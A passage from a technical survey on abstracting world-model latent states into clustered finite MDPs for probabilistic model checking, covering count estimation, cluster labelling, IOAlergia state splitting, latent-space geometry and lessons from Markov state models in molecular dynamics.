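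Time limits are harder to handle. In the example, the robot arrives in Narrow 169 times (60 + 90 + 19) but leaves or stays only 100 times, so 69 recordings must have ended there. The count estimate ignores them, which is reasonable if they would have continued like the others, but less so if the robot tends to get stuck just before the time runs out. Tappler and colleagues instead label the last state of a timed-out episode "bad". This treats running out of time as a failure, although the state may look no different from one visited earlier without any problem.

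The checker requires one initial state, but episodes may start in many clusters. Gross adds an artificial initial state that transitions to each cluster with probability equal to the fraction of patients in that condition on admission. The reported survival probability is therefore an average over incoming patients, and the probability for a particular patient may be much lower.

### Continuous actions

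A steering angle or a drug dose can take any value, so the same action hardly ever occurs twice and most counts would be 0 or 1. The standard solution is to divide the actions into bins. Choudhary and colleagues use five dose levels for intravenous fluids and five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which gives 25 actions. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added dimension, and a robot arm with seven joints and five levels per joint would have 78,125 actions. Binning also merges actions that may have different effects. The estimate for "high dose" is an average over the high doses that doctors gave, so a policy that always picks the top of the range may do better or worse than estimated.

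One can avoid binning by fixing the policy and ignoring the actions. The model then becomes a Markov chain, and the estimate is $N(i,j)/N(i)$, where $N(i)$ counts all recorded transitions from cluster $i$, including stays. In the example, the pooled counts for Narrow are 70 moves to Goal, 19 stays and 11 crashes, which gives a crash probability of 0.11/0.81 ≈ 0.136. This probability applies to a robot that mixes slow and fast driving as the recorded one did, so we can't use it to determine how much better or worse another policy would be.

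### Clusters with mixed labels

Labels such as "crash" belong to individual latent states, and k-means can put crash states and harmless ones in the same cluster. Suppose the crash states in the example had ended up inside Narrow rather than in a cluster of their own. There are three common ways to label the merged cluster, and the lowest crash probability depends entirely on which one we use:

| Rule | Effect on the merged cluster | `Pmin=? [F "crash"]` |
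|---|---|---|
| Majority label | No crash label, since most members are harmless | 0 |
| Cautious label | Crash label, since at least one member is a crash | 1 |
| Splitting | Crash members become a separate state | 0.032 |

The majority rule is dangerous for rare events because it can delete the event being queried. The cautious rule never omits a recorded crash, but here it makes a crash certain, since every route to Goal passes through Narrow. The cautious rule also depends on the label. For "goal", a cluster gets the label only if all its members have it.

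Splitting gives the most sensible answer in this case and is easy to do. One attaches the label to the cluster name before counting, so that "Narrow" and "Narrow, crash" are different states. Tappler and colleagues do this for "goal" and "bad" at every visited state. Splitting requires a reliable label for each latent state. The environment can supply the label in real rollouts, but in imagined rollouts it has to come from a prediction, such as the world model's estimate of the reward or of whether the episode continues. Errors in that prediction carry over into the finite model.

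Gross takes the labels from the cluster centres instead. A cluster is labelled "high SOFA" if its centre's score on SOFA, a measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter. With these labels, no treatment policy can bring the probability of reaching a high-SOFA state below 44%. But a centre is an average, and a cluster whose centre is just below the threshold may contain many patients above it. The 44% therefore applies to reaching a cluster with a high average score, which isn't quite the same as a patient reaching a high score.

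### Splitting clusters by their history

Even with clean labels, one state per cluster may be too few. The robot's risk in Narrow could depend on whether it arrived fast or slow, and the table above averages over both cases. Mao and colleagues' IOAlergia algorithm can detect such differences and represent one cluster with several states. Tappler and colleagues use it in CASTLE, where 256 clusters became 363 states in one task. Dong and colleagues use a related algorithm for recurrent networks.

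IOAlergia works on sequences of labels and actions, where the label is usually the name of the cluster:

1. Arrange all sequences in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one history, and two rollouts share a node for as long as their histories agree. The edges record how many rollouts followed them.
2. Make the root the first state of the new model. Its children are the first candidates.
3. Compare a candidate with the states accepted so far. If it passes a similarity test with one of them, merge the two and combine the counts of everything that follows. If it passes with none, accept it as a new state. In both cases, any new successors of accepted states become candidates.
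4. When no candidates are left, divide the counts to get probabilities.

Two nodes pass the test only if they have the same label and similar futures. Suppose the rollouts tried some action $n_1$ times in one node and $n_2$ times in the other, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of those tries that led to a particular next label. The test requires

$$|p_1 - p_2| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2/\varepsilon)}\,\left(n_1^{-1/2} + n_2^{-1/2}\right)$$

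for every action and every next label, and then repeats the comparison for the nodes that follow. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the test easier to pass and the model smaller. In the variant that Dong and colleagues use, a larger $\varepsilon$ has this effect, so the parameter does not carry over from one program to another.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 fast tries in Narrow followed a slow approach, with 1 crash, and the other 25 followed a fast approach, with 9 crashes. The crash rates, 0.04 and 0.36, differ by 0.32. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the value that Tappler and colleagues chose, the right-hand side is 0.69. The difference is smaller than that, so this comparison gives no reason to keep the nodes apart. With ten times as many tries and the same rates, the right-hand side falls to 0.22, which is below the difference, and Narrow becomes two states. The worst-case crash probability then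 rises from 0.20 to 0.36, because the checker can now combine a fast approach with fast driving in the passage.

If one of the two nodes being compared has no data for an action, the comparison for that action succeeds automatically. The algorithm therefore merges nodes by default and splits them only when their data differ enough. It will usually merge a rare, dangerous history into a more common, safer one.

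Mao and colleagues state that, as the amount of data grows without limit, the highest and lowest probabilities of reachability and other properties of single runs converge to the true ones. This guarantee does not extend to all of PCTL, a logic that can nest probability statements. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) adds that convergence needs an $\varepsilon$ that depends on the amount of data. The guarantee also assumes that the true system is a finite MDP in which the current state, the action and the next label determine the next state.

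One of their experiments shows what can happen when this assumption fails. They simulated a slot machine with two kinds of "bar" symbol on one reel, which look the same but change the odds on the other reels. The learned model still estimated the overall chances of winning each prize well. But in one situation with two bars showing and one spin left, the true probability of a third bar was 0.30, and the learned models estimated it at between 0.03 and 0.07.

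Clustering latent states gives no reason to expect that the assumption holds. Two latent states in the same cluster can have different futures, like the two kinds of bar, and the cluster name doesn't record the difference. IOAlergia can separate them only if the difference shows up in the preceding clusters and actions. Otherwise they share one state of the finite model, even though the network represents them with different vectors.

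## Whether nearby latent states behave alike

Clustering with k-means gives nearby latent states the same transition probabilities, which works well if they have similar futures. States that are very close together usually do, because the networks that predict the next latent state and the reward are normally continuous functions. The more steeply the networks' outputs can change (the larger their Lipschitz constants), the closer together the states must be, and a cluster may be much wider than the distance required.

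### Stretching and bending the latent space

Accurate prediction does not determine distances in the latent space, as Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove. Let $E$ be the encoder, $h$ the latent dynamics and $T$ the true, deterministic dynamics of the environment. The world model is exact if $h(E(s), a) = E(T(s, a))$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. Now pick any invertible matrix $M$ and define a second model:

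$$E'(s) = M E(s), \qquad h'(z, a) = M\, h(M^{-1} z, a)$$

Then $h'(E'(s), a) = M h(E(s), a) = M E(T(s, a)) = E'(T(s, a))$, so the second model is exact too. The decoder and the reward predictor can also apply $M^{-1}$ to their input, so that both models predict the same images and rewards for every sequence of actions. But their latent distances differ. Unless the current state and two goals lie on one line in the latent space, some choice of $M$ puts the first goal a thousand times farther from the current state than the second, and another choice does the reverse.

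Rescaling one entry of the latent state can change the clusters, even with only four points. Suppose the first entry of a robot's latent state shows whether the floor is dry (0) or icy (3), and the second shows whether the walls are grey (0) or white (2). A second network stores the wall entry multiplied by 3 and divides it by 3 wherever it uses it.

| Situation | Crash probability when driving fast | First network | Second network |
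|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, grey walls | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dry floor, white walls | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| Icy floor, grey walls | 0.4 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Icy floor, white walls | 0.4 | (3, 2) | (3, 6) |

The two networks make identical predictions, but k-means with two clusters groups their latent states differently. In the first network, grouping by floor gives $J = 4$ and grouping by wall colour gives $J = 9$, so k-means separates dry floors from icy ones. In the second, the values are 36 and 9, so it separates grey walls from white ones. If the data contain all four situations equally often, the first clustered MDP has crash probabilities of 0 and 0.4, and the second has 0.2 in both clusters.

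Standardising the entries removes the effect of the stretch, but here it leaves the two groupings tied at $J = 4$, so the result depends on the initial centres. Standardising also can't undo a bend, and the argument works for any invertible map in place of $M$, including one that rolls up a flat sheet until its far ends nearly touch. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026), a paper on learning simple equations for latent dynamics, found that learned coordinates need not match the original state even after stretching, rotating and shifting. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) states more generally that a model determines a distance only if every transformation that leaves the model's predictions unchanged also leaves that distance unchanged.

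Although distorted networks exist, some training methods rule out most distortions under certain conditions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that pushes latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution. It proves that the method recovers the world's underlying variables, up to simple symmetries such as rotation, if and only if those variables are Gaussian. For models with actions, *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves recovery up to a rotation or reflection if the recorded actions vary enough in each state and some other conditions hold. Rotations and reflections leave k-means clusters unchanged. But even when the latent space reproduces physical coordinates perfectly, k-means can group states that behave differently, because two positions a few centimetres apart may have a wall between them.

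### Clusters that cross walls

*PcLast* (Koul, Sujit and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the wall problem in simulated mazes. A ball moves through a maze, and the network receives an image marking the ball's position. The researchers recorded 500,000 transitions in each maze under a random policy.

Koul and colleagues first trained an encoder with an inverse dynamics method called ACRO. Given two observations some steps apart, a network predicts the first action the agent took between them. The encoder therefore keeps what the agent controls, here the ball's position, and drops distractions such as unrelated background images. They then applied k-means to the encoder's output vectors. Some clusters extended across walls in a spiral maze, and some consisted of disconnected patches in a hallway maze.

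Their remedy is a second network, $\psi$, which maps the encoder's output to a new space where distance reflects how quickly the agent gets from one state to another. To train it, they take pairs of states from the same rollout, at most a set number of steps apart, and pairs in which the second state is a random one from the data. The estimated probability that a pair $(A, B)$ is of the first kind is

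$$p = \sigma\!\left(e^{\alpha} - e^{\beta} \lVert \psi(A) - \psi(B) \rVert^2\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\psi$ together. The loss is $-\log p$ for pairs from the same rollout and $-\log(1 - p)$ for random pairs. With $e^{\alpha} = 2$ and $e^{\beta} = 1$, for example, $p$ is 0.88 at distance 0 and 0.12 at distance 2. Training pulls together states that follow each other within a few steps and pushes random pairs apart. Positions on opposite sides of a wall rarely follow each other so soon, so they end up apart. K-means clusters in the new space do not span walls, and the transitions between them match the layout of the maze.

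The planner uses these clusters as the nodes of a graph. It draws an edge from one cluster to another if the data contain a transition between them, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the next cluster on the way to the goal. That cluster's centre becomes a waypoint. A low-level planner then samples action sequences, simulates them with the learned latent dynamics and refines the best ones to reach the waypoint. Koul and colleagues also stack several graphs, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 clusters in one example. Planning time fell from 0.265 to 0.07 milliseconds when they used five levels in total instead of two, but success did not improve significantly.

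The table shows the percentage of goals reached. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which here uses no clusters.

| Method | Hallway | Rooms | Spiral | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on images | 6.7 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 86 |
| PPO on inverse-dynamics vectors | 10.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 84 |
| PPO on PcLast vectors | 66.7 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 78 |
| Low-level planner on PcLast vectors | 86.7 | 69.3 | 50.0 | not reported |
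| Planner with PcLast cluster graphs | 97.8 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 95 |

PcLast does not help PPO with the robot arm, which has no obstacles. This fits the explanation that walls cause the problem. PcLast's advantage also depends on the learning algorithm. With CQL, which learns only from recorded data, PcLast vectors did better than inverse-dynamics vectors in the hallway maze but not in the other two mazes. Training the encoder on the contrastive loss, without a separate $\psi$, lowered the graph planner's success to between 79% and 89% in the three mazes.

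These results support using the cluster graph as a planning aid, but they don't measure how much clusters that cross walls harm planning. Koul and colleagues judged the inverse-dynamics clusters by eye and did not run the graph planner on them. Their graph also has no transition probabilities, so it is simpler than a clustered MDP and can't be used to judge how accurate a reachability probability would be.

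PcLast is also limited for safety properties because its loss treats a pair of states the same in both directions. The derivation assumes that a path back exists with the same number of steps, but a robot cannot return from a crash. Training still pulls the crash state and the state just before it together, because they are one step apart. Sommer and Schilling prove that no symmetric distance can represent one-way reachability exactly.

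Xia and colleagues applied k-means with 20 clusters to the latent states of a world model for first-person views of fixed 3D environments. When they trained the encoder mainly for reconstruction, individual clusters were scattered over distant parts of the map. They suggest this happened because walls of the same colour look alike and so get similar vectors. The model's imagined rollouts also jumped between such places. A contrastive loss that pulls together frames from the same short stretch of a rollout gave compact, connected clusters. The experiment is close to the first half of the clustering procedure, but the evidence is again visual, and they did not count transitions.

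### How far latent distance can be trusted

Several studies from 2026 examine latent distances in LeWorldModel, which predicts latent vectors with 192 entries and does not reconstruct images. Its planner simulates many action sequences and ranks them by how close they end to the goal in latent space, so plans fail when these distances are misleading. A common test is TwoRoom, a simulation in which a dot must pass through a doorway to reach the other room.

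Latent distance tracks path length near the goal but not farther away. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared latent distance with the length of the shortest feasible path for every position on a grid. For one goal, the rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole map. The paper suggests that the latent states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, that bends back towards itself. Methods that preserve each point's nearest neighbours, such as t-SNE, unfolded the latent states into a recognisable map of the rooms. PCA made the rooms overlap, so running k-means after PCA could group states from different rooms.

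You et al. therefore measure distance along the manifold. They connect latent states that are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours and add up the Euclidean lengths of the links on the shortest path. For the most distant goals, this raised planning success from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 13% to 28% in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Prediction errors do not explain the gain, since success in TwoRoom still rose from 19% to 100% when a simulator supplied exact outcomes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also finds that failures on distant goals persist with exact dynamics.

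These results are mainly evidence against using large clusters, because small clusters rely only on short distances, which were fairly reliable in TwoRoom. One could also cluster by path length along the neighbour graph instead of Euclidean distance, but You and colleagues did not test this.

Two papers report opposite effects of the TwoRoom wall on latent distance. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared pairs of positions the same physical distance apart and found that the squared latent distance was 4% smaller when the wall lay between them. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that, in another trained copy of LeWorldModel, pairs in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as pairs in the same room. The paper cautions that it tested only one copy, trained before the training pipeline was corrected. Accurate prediction does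 not determine the distances between latent states, so this disagreement is unsurprising, and a k-means result from one training run may not hold for the next.

A latent vector can contain information that the distances between vectors don't reflect. In Singh's model, a linear readout recovered the dot's position almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), but the correlation between latent distance and physical distance was only 0.43. A successful readout is weak evidence that k-means will find sensible groups. Prediction error is no better as a guide. Singh compared only four trained copies, with several differences in their training settings, and the copy with the largest one-step error had the most faithful distances.

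Replacing latent distance doesn't always help. Sommer and Schilling replaced it with a trained network's estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With one standard planner, this raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 13% to 73%. But it lowered success from 99% to 88% on Reacher, a two-jointed arm with no walls to avoid.

How far each action moves the latent state also matters. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, penalised changes of direction between successive latent movements. The strongest penalty raised success from 90% to 99% in TwoRoom but cut it from 95% to 21% in PushT. It also generally made the predicted next state less sensitive to the action. They did no clustering, but if two actions lead to nearly the same latent state, k-means is more likely to put both outcomes in one cluster, and the finite model then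 can't show that the choice of action mattered.

### How a bad grouping distorts the answer

A cluster that crosses a wall can create paths that the environment does not allow. Suppose a solid wall divides a room, the robot starts on the west side and the goal is on the east side. One cluster, Wall, contains positions on both sides. The data include 100 attempts to drive east from this cluster. In 60 of them the robot was on the west side, hit the wall and stayed in the cluster. In the other 40, from rollouts that began on the east side, it reached the goal. The highest probability of reaching the goal from Wall then satisfies

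$$v = 0.4 + 0.6\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 1$$

The checker reports a success probability of 1, although the true probability from the west side is 0. It would report the same if only one of the 100 attempts were from the east, because the robot in the finite model can keep trying until it passes through the wall. Limiting the number of steps reduces the error. Splitting the cluster by history, as IOAlergia does, can also help if rollouts reach the two sides from different clusters. If a hazard were behind the wall instead of a goal, the same mistake would produce a false alarm.

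A bad grouping can also erase a distinction that matters to the property being checked. In the floor example, clusters based on wall colour give fast driving a crash probability of 0.2, half the true risk on ice. If driving slowly on ice is safe, the robot can meet a tight deadline by driving fast on dry floors and slowly on icy ones, but no memoryless policy in the clustered MDP can do this because each cluster contains both floors. `Pmin=? [F "crash"]` may then be 0 because the robot can always drive slowly, but a query that also requires it to arrive on time can overstate the risk.

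When objects come into contact, states a tiny distance apart can behave differently. You et al. point out that a gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, while one that has grasped it can. If the encoder places these states close together, k-means will probably put them in the same cluster. This may be harmless when checking whether the gripper enters a restricted area, but when checking whether it lifts the cube, the cluster combines states in which the next action succeeds with states in which it cannot.

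## How well the clustered model reproduces dynamics over many steps

When a cluster combines latent states with different futures, its estimated transition probabilities depend on which of those states the rollouts visited. More data makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this dependence. Predictions over several steps can be wrong even when every one-step probability is correct on average.

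### What the counts converge to

The within-cluster distribution $\mu(z \mid i, a)$ is the share of tries of action $a$ in cluster $i$ that began in latent state $z$. With unlimited data, the count estimate approaches

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i, a) \;\to\; \sum_{z \in i} \mu(z \mid i, a)\, P(j \mid z, a)$$

where $P(j \mid z, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the system from $z$ into cluster $j$. If latent states vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

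Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, give this limit for MDPs whose continuous states are divided into bins. A single fixed policy must collect the data, try every action in every bin infinitely often, and lead to a unique long-run distribution over states. That distribution determines the weights on the states within each bin. The data-collecting policy therefore fixes the weights in a model learned from counts, whereas someone who builds a finite model from known equations can choose them freely, for example by putting all of a bin's weight on its median.

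Q-learning involves the same averaging, even though it estimates the long-term value of each action directly, without a table of transitions. According to *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021), Q-learning on binned states converges to the optimal values of a finite MDP whose weights again come from the policy that collected the data. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) describes building that MDP from counts as "forcing the data into a Markovian model".

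### Probabilities that belong to a policy

Suppose a car's latent states $z_1$ and $z_2$ share a cluster. Braking is safe in $z_1$, but in $z_2$ the car is on ice and braking always causes a crash. If the data-collecting policy visited $z_1$ 99 times as often as $z_2$ and was equally likely to brake in either, braking has a 1% crash risk in the clustered model. A new policy that always arrives at $z_2$ and brakes there crashes every time.

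The worst-case query `Pmax=? [F "crash"]` doesn't reveal the danger, because braking in this cluster carries the same 1% risk under every policy of the clustered MDP. The query maximizes over the car's actions, but not over the latent states within the cluster.

If two policies produce different within-cluster distributions, their transition probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. In the example this distance is 0.99, too close to the maximum of 1 for this bound on the error to be useful.

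The data can mislead even about the policy that produced them. A Dreamer agent chooses its actions from the full latent state, so it may learn to brake only in $z_1$. The braking data then contain no examples from $z_2$, and the model's estimated risk is zero. A policy in the clustered MDP depends only on the cluster, so it would brake in both states. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by defining the weights separately for each action. If the agent chooses actions at random or from the cluster alone during data collection, the weights are the same for all actions, but they still depend on how the agent reached the cluster.

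Adding data from a new policy shifts the average without separating the two cases. If the old data contain 100 braking attempts with one crash and the new policy adds 50 attempts that all end in crashes, the pooled estimate is 51/150, or 34%, which is wrong for both policies.

### Correct single steps, wrong sequences

An object moves deterministically through three clusters, from Left to Middle to Right and back through Middle to Left, then repeats the cycle. Half of the recorded transitions from Middle lead to Left and half to Right, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5, which exactly matches the true frequencies. The table compares the model's predictions with what happens when the object starts in Left.

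| Quantity | Truth | Clustered model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in Left after two steps | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of being in Left after four steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of reaching Right within two steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of ever reaching Right | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run share of time in Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Middle cluster contains two latent states, one with the object moving right and one with it moving left, but the cluster name does not record the direction. The long-run figures are still correct, so comparing average occupancy would not reveal that the direction is missing.

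### The same recipe in molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics programs simulate how the atoms in a molecule move. For more than twenty years, researchers have summarised these simulations with Markov state models, which are essentially clustered models without actions. *Unsupervised Learning Methods for Molecular Simulation Data* (Glielmo, Husic and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical procedure. Researchers first compute features such as the angles between atoms, and may then project these onto coordinates that change slowly. They next cluster the data, often with k-means, count the transitions between clusters and test the resulting model. VAMPnets, a type of neural network, learn the coordinates and the states together.

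The main addition to the procedure is the lag time $\tau$. Researchers count transitions between the system's current cluster and its cluster $\tau$ steps later, rather than between consecutive recordings. This gives the system time to move around inside its cluster, so its future depends less on where in the cluster it started and can be predicted better from the cluster alone.

In the back-and-forth cycle, a lag of two steps makes the model exact for even numbers of steps. Left leads to Right, Right leads to Left, and Middle leads back to Middle. But a model started in Left never visits Middle. If Middle were labeled "restricted area", the checker would wrongly report that the object never enters it.

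In *Markov state models revisited*, Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) describe the ideal lag as much longer than the time the system needs to settle within a cluster and much shorter than the time it needs to leave. There may be no lag that satisfies both conditions. Cvetković, Lie and Conrad (2019) point out in *A convergent discretisation method for transition path theory for diffusion processes* that the choice is heuristic in practice.

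### Implied timescales and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test

Two tests help to choose the lag time $\tau$. Both use the transition matrix $T(\tau)$, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one cluster to another in time $\tau$.

The first test examines the matrix's eigenvalues. The largest is 1 and corresponds to the long-run distribution. An eigenvalue $\lambda(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 is the fraction of a particular deviation from that distribution that remains after one lag. The corresponding implied timescale is

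$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda(\tau)}$$

This is the time the deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. If the clusters behaved like a true Markov chain, doubling the lag would square the eigenvalue and leave $t$ unchanged. Researchers therefore plot $t$ against $\tau$ and pick a lag at which the curve has levelled off.

Aristoff and colleagues use an example that is small enough to calculate by hand. A walker moves along eight positions in a row. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays put with probability 1/3 each, except that at either end it stays with probability 2/3. Grouping neighbouring positions in pairs gives four clusters. The slowest process in the full chain has a timescale of 19.2 steps, and the clustered model approaches this value only slowly:

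| Lag (steps) | Slowest implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 18.5 |

With a lag of one step, the model's state stops depending on its starting point about twice as fast as the real walker's does. With a lag of 20 steps, the timescale is nearly right, but the model leaves out most of what happens within each 20-step interval.

The second test, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, checks predictions over several lags directly:

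$$T(n\tau) \approx T(\tau)^n$$

The left side comes from counting transitions over the longer time $n\tau$, and the right side from applying the short-lag model $n$ times. In the cycle example with $\tau = 1$ and $n = 2$, the counted probability of returning to Left is 0, while the short-lag model predicts 0.5. For the walker, the probability of being in the first cluster two steps after a long-run visit there is 0.78, while the one-step model predicts 0.72.

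Checking that the timescales level off is not enough, because it does not test the eigenvectors. *Exploration of the Misfolding Mechanism of Transthyretin Monomer*, a 2019 study of a protein with 200 k-means clusters, therefore added a Chapman–Kolmogorov test after the timescales levelled off at about 3 nanoseconds. The predictions matched well, but the test compared five large groups of clusters, so it could have missed errors within those groups.

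A model can also pass the test while containing no information about how the system moves. Qaisrani, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields*, simulated six particles hopping among 12 sites, each of which could hold only one particle. Their model tracked single sites rather than the 924 possible arrangements of all six particles. It passed only at lags so long that the starting site no longer mattered and every prediction was the long-run distribution.

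Rare events create another difficulty for model checking. Qaisrani and colleagues measure the mismatch by a norm of the whole matrix, relative to the norm of $T(n\tau)$. If the true probability of a crash is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.001, the error barely affects this measure, so it is safer to compare the crash probabilities directly.

### Bias from badly distributed starting points

Many molecular simulations are too short to reach their long-run distribution, so the transition counts weight the points within each cluster incorrectly. *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (Nüske, Wu and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the error that remains even with infinitely many short simulations. Each slow process contributes a term proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda(\tau)$, so the error shrinks exponentially as the lag $\tau$ grows. The error also vanishes if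 the clusters are fine enough that the eigenfunctions of the slow processes are constant within each cluster.

Starting each simulation from the right distribution within its starting cluster corrects the bias in only the first transition, because the distribution changes afterwards. Discarding the beginning of each simulation reduces the bias but doesn't reliably remove it, and it wastes data.

Nüske and colleagues' correction also counts sequences of two transitions, such as from cluster 1 to 2 to 3, which show whether the system's behaviour in the middle cluster depends on where it came from. A matrix decomposition combines the one-step and two-step counts to estimate the transition matrix that data sampled from the long-run distribution would have given. They tested the correction on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, using 40 k-means clusters and about 11,000 simulations of 20 picoseconds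 each. The simulations began from only eight structures and were far shorter than the slowest process, which takes about 1,400 picoseconds. The corrected model recovered the long-run probability of one region of the molecule's shapes at lags of 0.5 picoseconds and above, whereas the estimate from uncorrected counts was biased.

The correction cannot fix a poor clustering. In another test, 16 badly placed clusters made the timescales ten times too short, with or without the correction. A separate estimate, which uses the same two-step counts but does not assume that the clusters form a Markov chain, recovered the right timescales. A large gap between this estimate's timescales and the corrected model's is therefore a useful sign that the clusters are too coarse.

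### The 2026 error analysis and its corrections

A clustered model that uses the correct long-run weights can still give the wrong answer to a particular question. Aristoff and colleagues show this with the eight-position walker, using exact long-run probabilities instead of data. A walker that has just entered the first pair of positions from the right takes 60 steps on average to reach the last pair, but the clustered model gives 36.

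In the long run, the walker spends equal time in both positions of each middle cluster. But on trips from the first cluster to the last, it spends more time in the position nearer the start, because the trip ends when it reaches the last cluster. In the third cluster, the ratio is 2 to 1. The clustered model doesn't account for this, so it overestimates the walker's chance of moving toward the last cluster.

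Their remedy is to build a second matrix for trips in that direction. They count transitions only in the parts of the recordings where the walker has visited the first pair more recently than the last pair, and end each part when the walker reaches the last pair. The probability of moving from the third cluster to the last pair is then 1/9 instead of 1/6, and the average travel time is exactly 60 steps. Other questions need both matrices. For example, the probability of reaching the last pair before the first, starting from the second pair, is 0.30. The ordinary clustered model gives 0.33, while the ratio of long-run probabilities from the two matrices gives the correct value.

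Aristoff and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the error in such a probability. Let $q$ be the vector of true probabilities, averaged within each cluster, and $\hat{q}$ the model's answer. For the clusters between the two ends,

$$\hat{q} - q = (I - T^{\circ})^{-1} d, \qquad d = Tq - q$$

where $T^{\circ}$ contains only the transitions among these clusters, and $d$ uses only their entries. The vector $d$ measures how badly the true probabilities fit the model's one-step equations, and the inverse matrix counts how often the model visits each cluster before it reaches either end. In the example, $d$ is only 0.017 in the second cluster and −0.017 in the third. A walker starting in the second cluster visits it four times and the third twice on average, so the error is 4 × 0.017 − 2 × 0.017 ≈ 0.033. Small mismatches can thus add up in clusters where the system lingers. The formula requires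 the true probabilities, so it explains errors but can't tell us how large they are in a new model.

Both matrices also require the correct within-cluster distributions, which real data rarely have. Kania, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *RiteWeight*, address this by reweighting the recordings:

1. Cut the recordings into single transitions and give each one a weight.
2. Group the data into random clusters and build a transition matrix from the weighted counts.
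3. Compute the matrix's long-run distribution and rescale the weights so that each cluster's total matches it.
4. Repeat with new random clusters.

Each round leaves the relative weights within a cluster unchanged, but the next clustering divides the data differently, so transitions that shared a cluster can then receive different weights. Kania and colleagues report that the method recovers the long-run distribution accurately even when the clusters do not behave like a Markov chain. The method cannot supply transitions from regions that are absent from the recordings.

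### What carries over to world models

The tests carry over easily if the policy is fixed. One can then compare the clustered model's predictions over 5, 10 or 50 steps with held-out rollouts. Imagined rollouts can supply extra test data, but they measure only how well the clustered model matches the world model.

The second matrix has a counterpart in episodes that start afresh after each goal or crash. Suppose one policy collected all the episodes and every episode ended in one of these two outcomes. The Markov chain counted from these episodes then gives exactly the recorded share of crashes, provided it starts in each cluster as often as the episodes did. To see why, let $S_j$ be the number of episodes that start in cluster $j$ and $N_j$ the number of visits to it. Every visit is either a start or an arrival from another step, so

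$$N_j = S_j + \sum_i N_i\, \hat{P}(j \mid i)$$

The expected visits in the clustered model satisfy the same equations, so the model reaches Crash as often as the episodes do, however badly the clusters mix latent states. But one could get the same number by counting crashed episodes. This match does not extend to queries with a step limit, as the cycle example shows, or to other starting points and policies.

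Actions make the tests harder. A Chapman–Kolmogorov test would have to compare predictions for each sequence of actions, and with four actions there are 1,024 sequences of five steps. Few of them will occur often enough in real rollouts to test. Actions also complicate the use of longer lag times. With a lag of five steps, the model must either repeat one action five times or treat each of the 1,024 sequences as a separate action. The first option excludes policies that react sooner, and the second leaves little data for each sequence. The query `F<=7` would also mean seven lags, or 35 steps. The model still captures crashes if Crash is an absorbing state, but it can miss a brief visit to a forbidden area between two recorded steps.

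Many of the molecular methods also assume equilibrium, in which every movement is as frequent as its reverse. Nüske and colleagues' derivation assumes this, as does Aristoff and colleagues' formula for the probability of reaching one end before the other. Fornace and Lindsey (2025), in *An approximation theory for Markov chain compression*, prove error bounds for reduced Markov chains, but only for reversible ones, and the bounds don't cover very short times. Crashes are irreversible, so none of these results applies directly. Forcing the counts to be symmetric, as some software for Markov state models does, would create transitions out of the Crash state. Glielmo and colleagues describe Koopman models, a generalisation that does not assume reversibility and can handle systems under an external force.

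Correcting the weights is the hardest part to transfer from molecules to agents. A molecule follows the same physical laws throughout, so its data can sensibly be reweighted towards one known target. An agent's within-cluster distributions depend on its policy, and a query such as `Pmax` ranges over all policies. With 100 clusters and four actions, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ policies that pick one fixed action per cluster. Reweighting could in principle correct the model for any one of these policies, if the data cover the latent states it visits, but the checker uses the same transition table for all of them.

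## How far values and probabilities carry over

According to the theory of state aggregation, if all latent states in a cluster are alike in certain respects, then certain quantities computed on the clustered MDP are exactly or approximately right for the original system. The original system is either the environment or the world model, whichever produced the rollouts.

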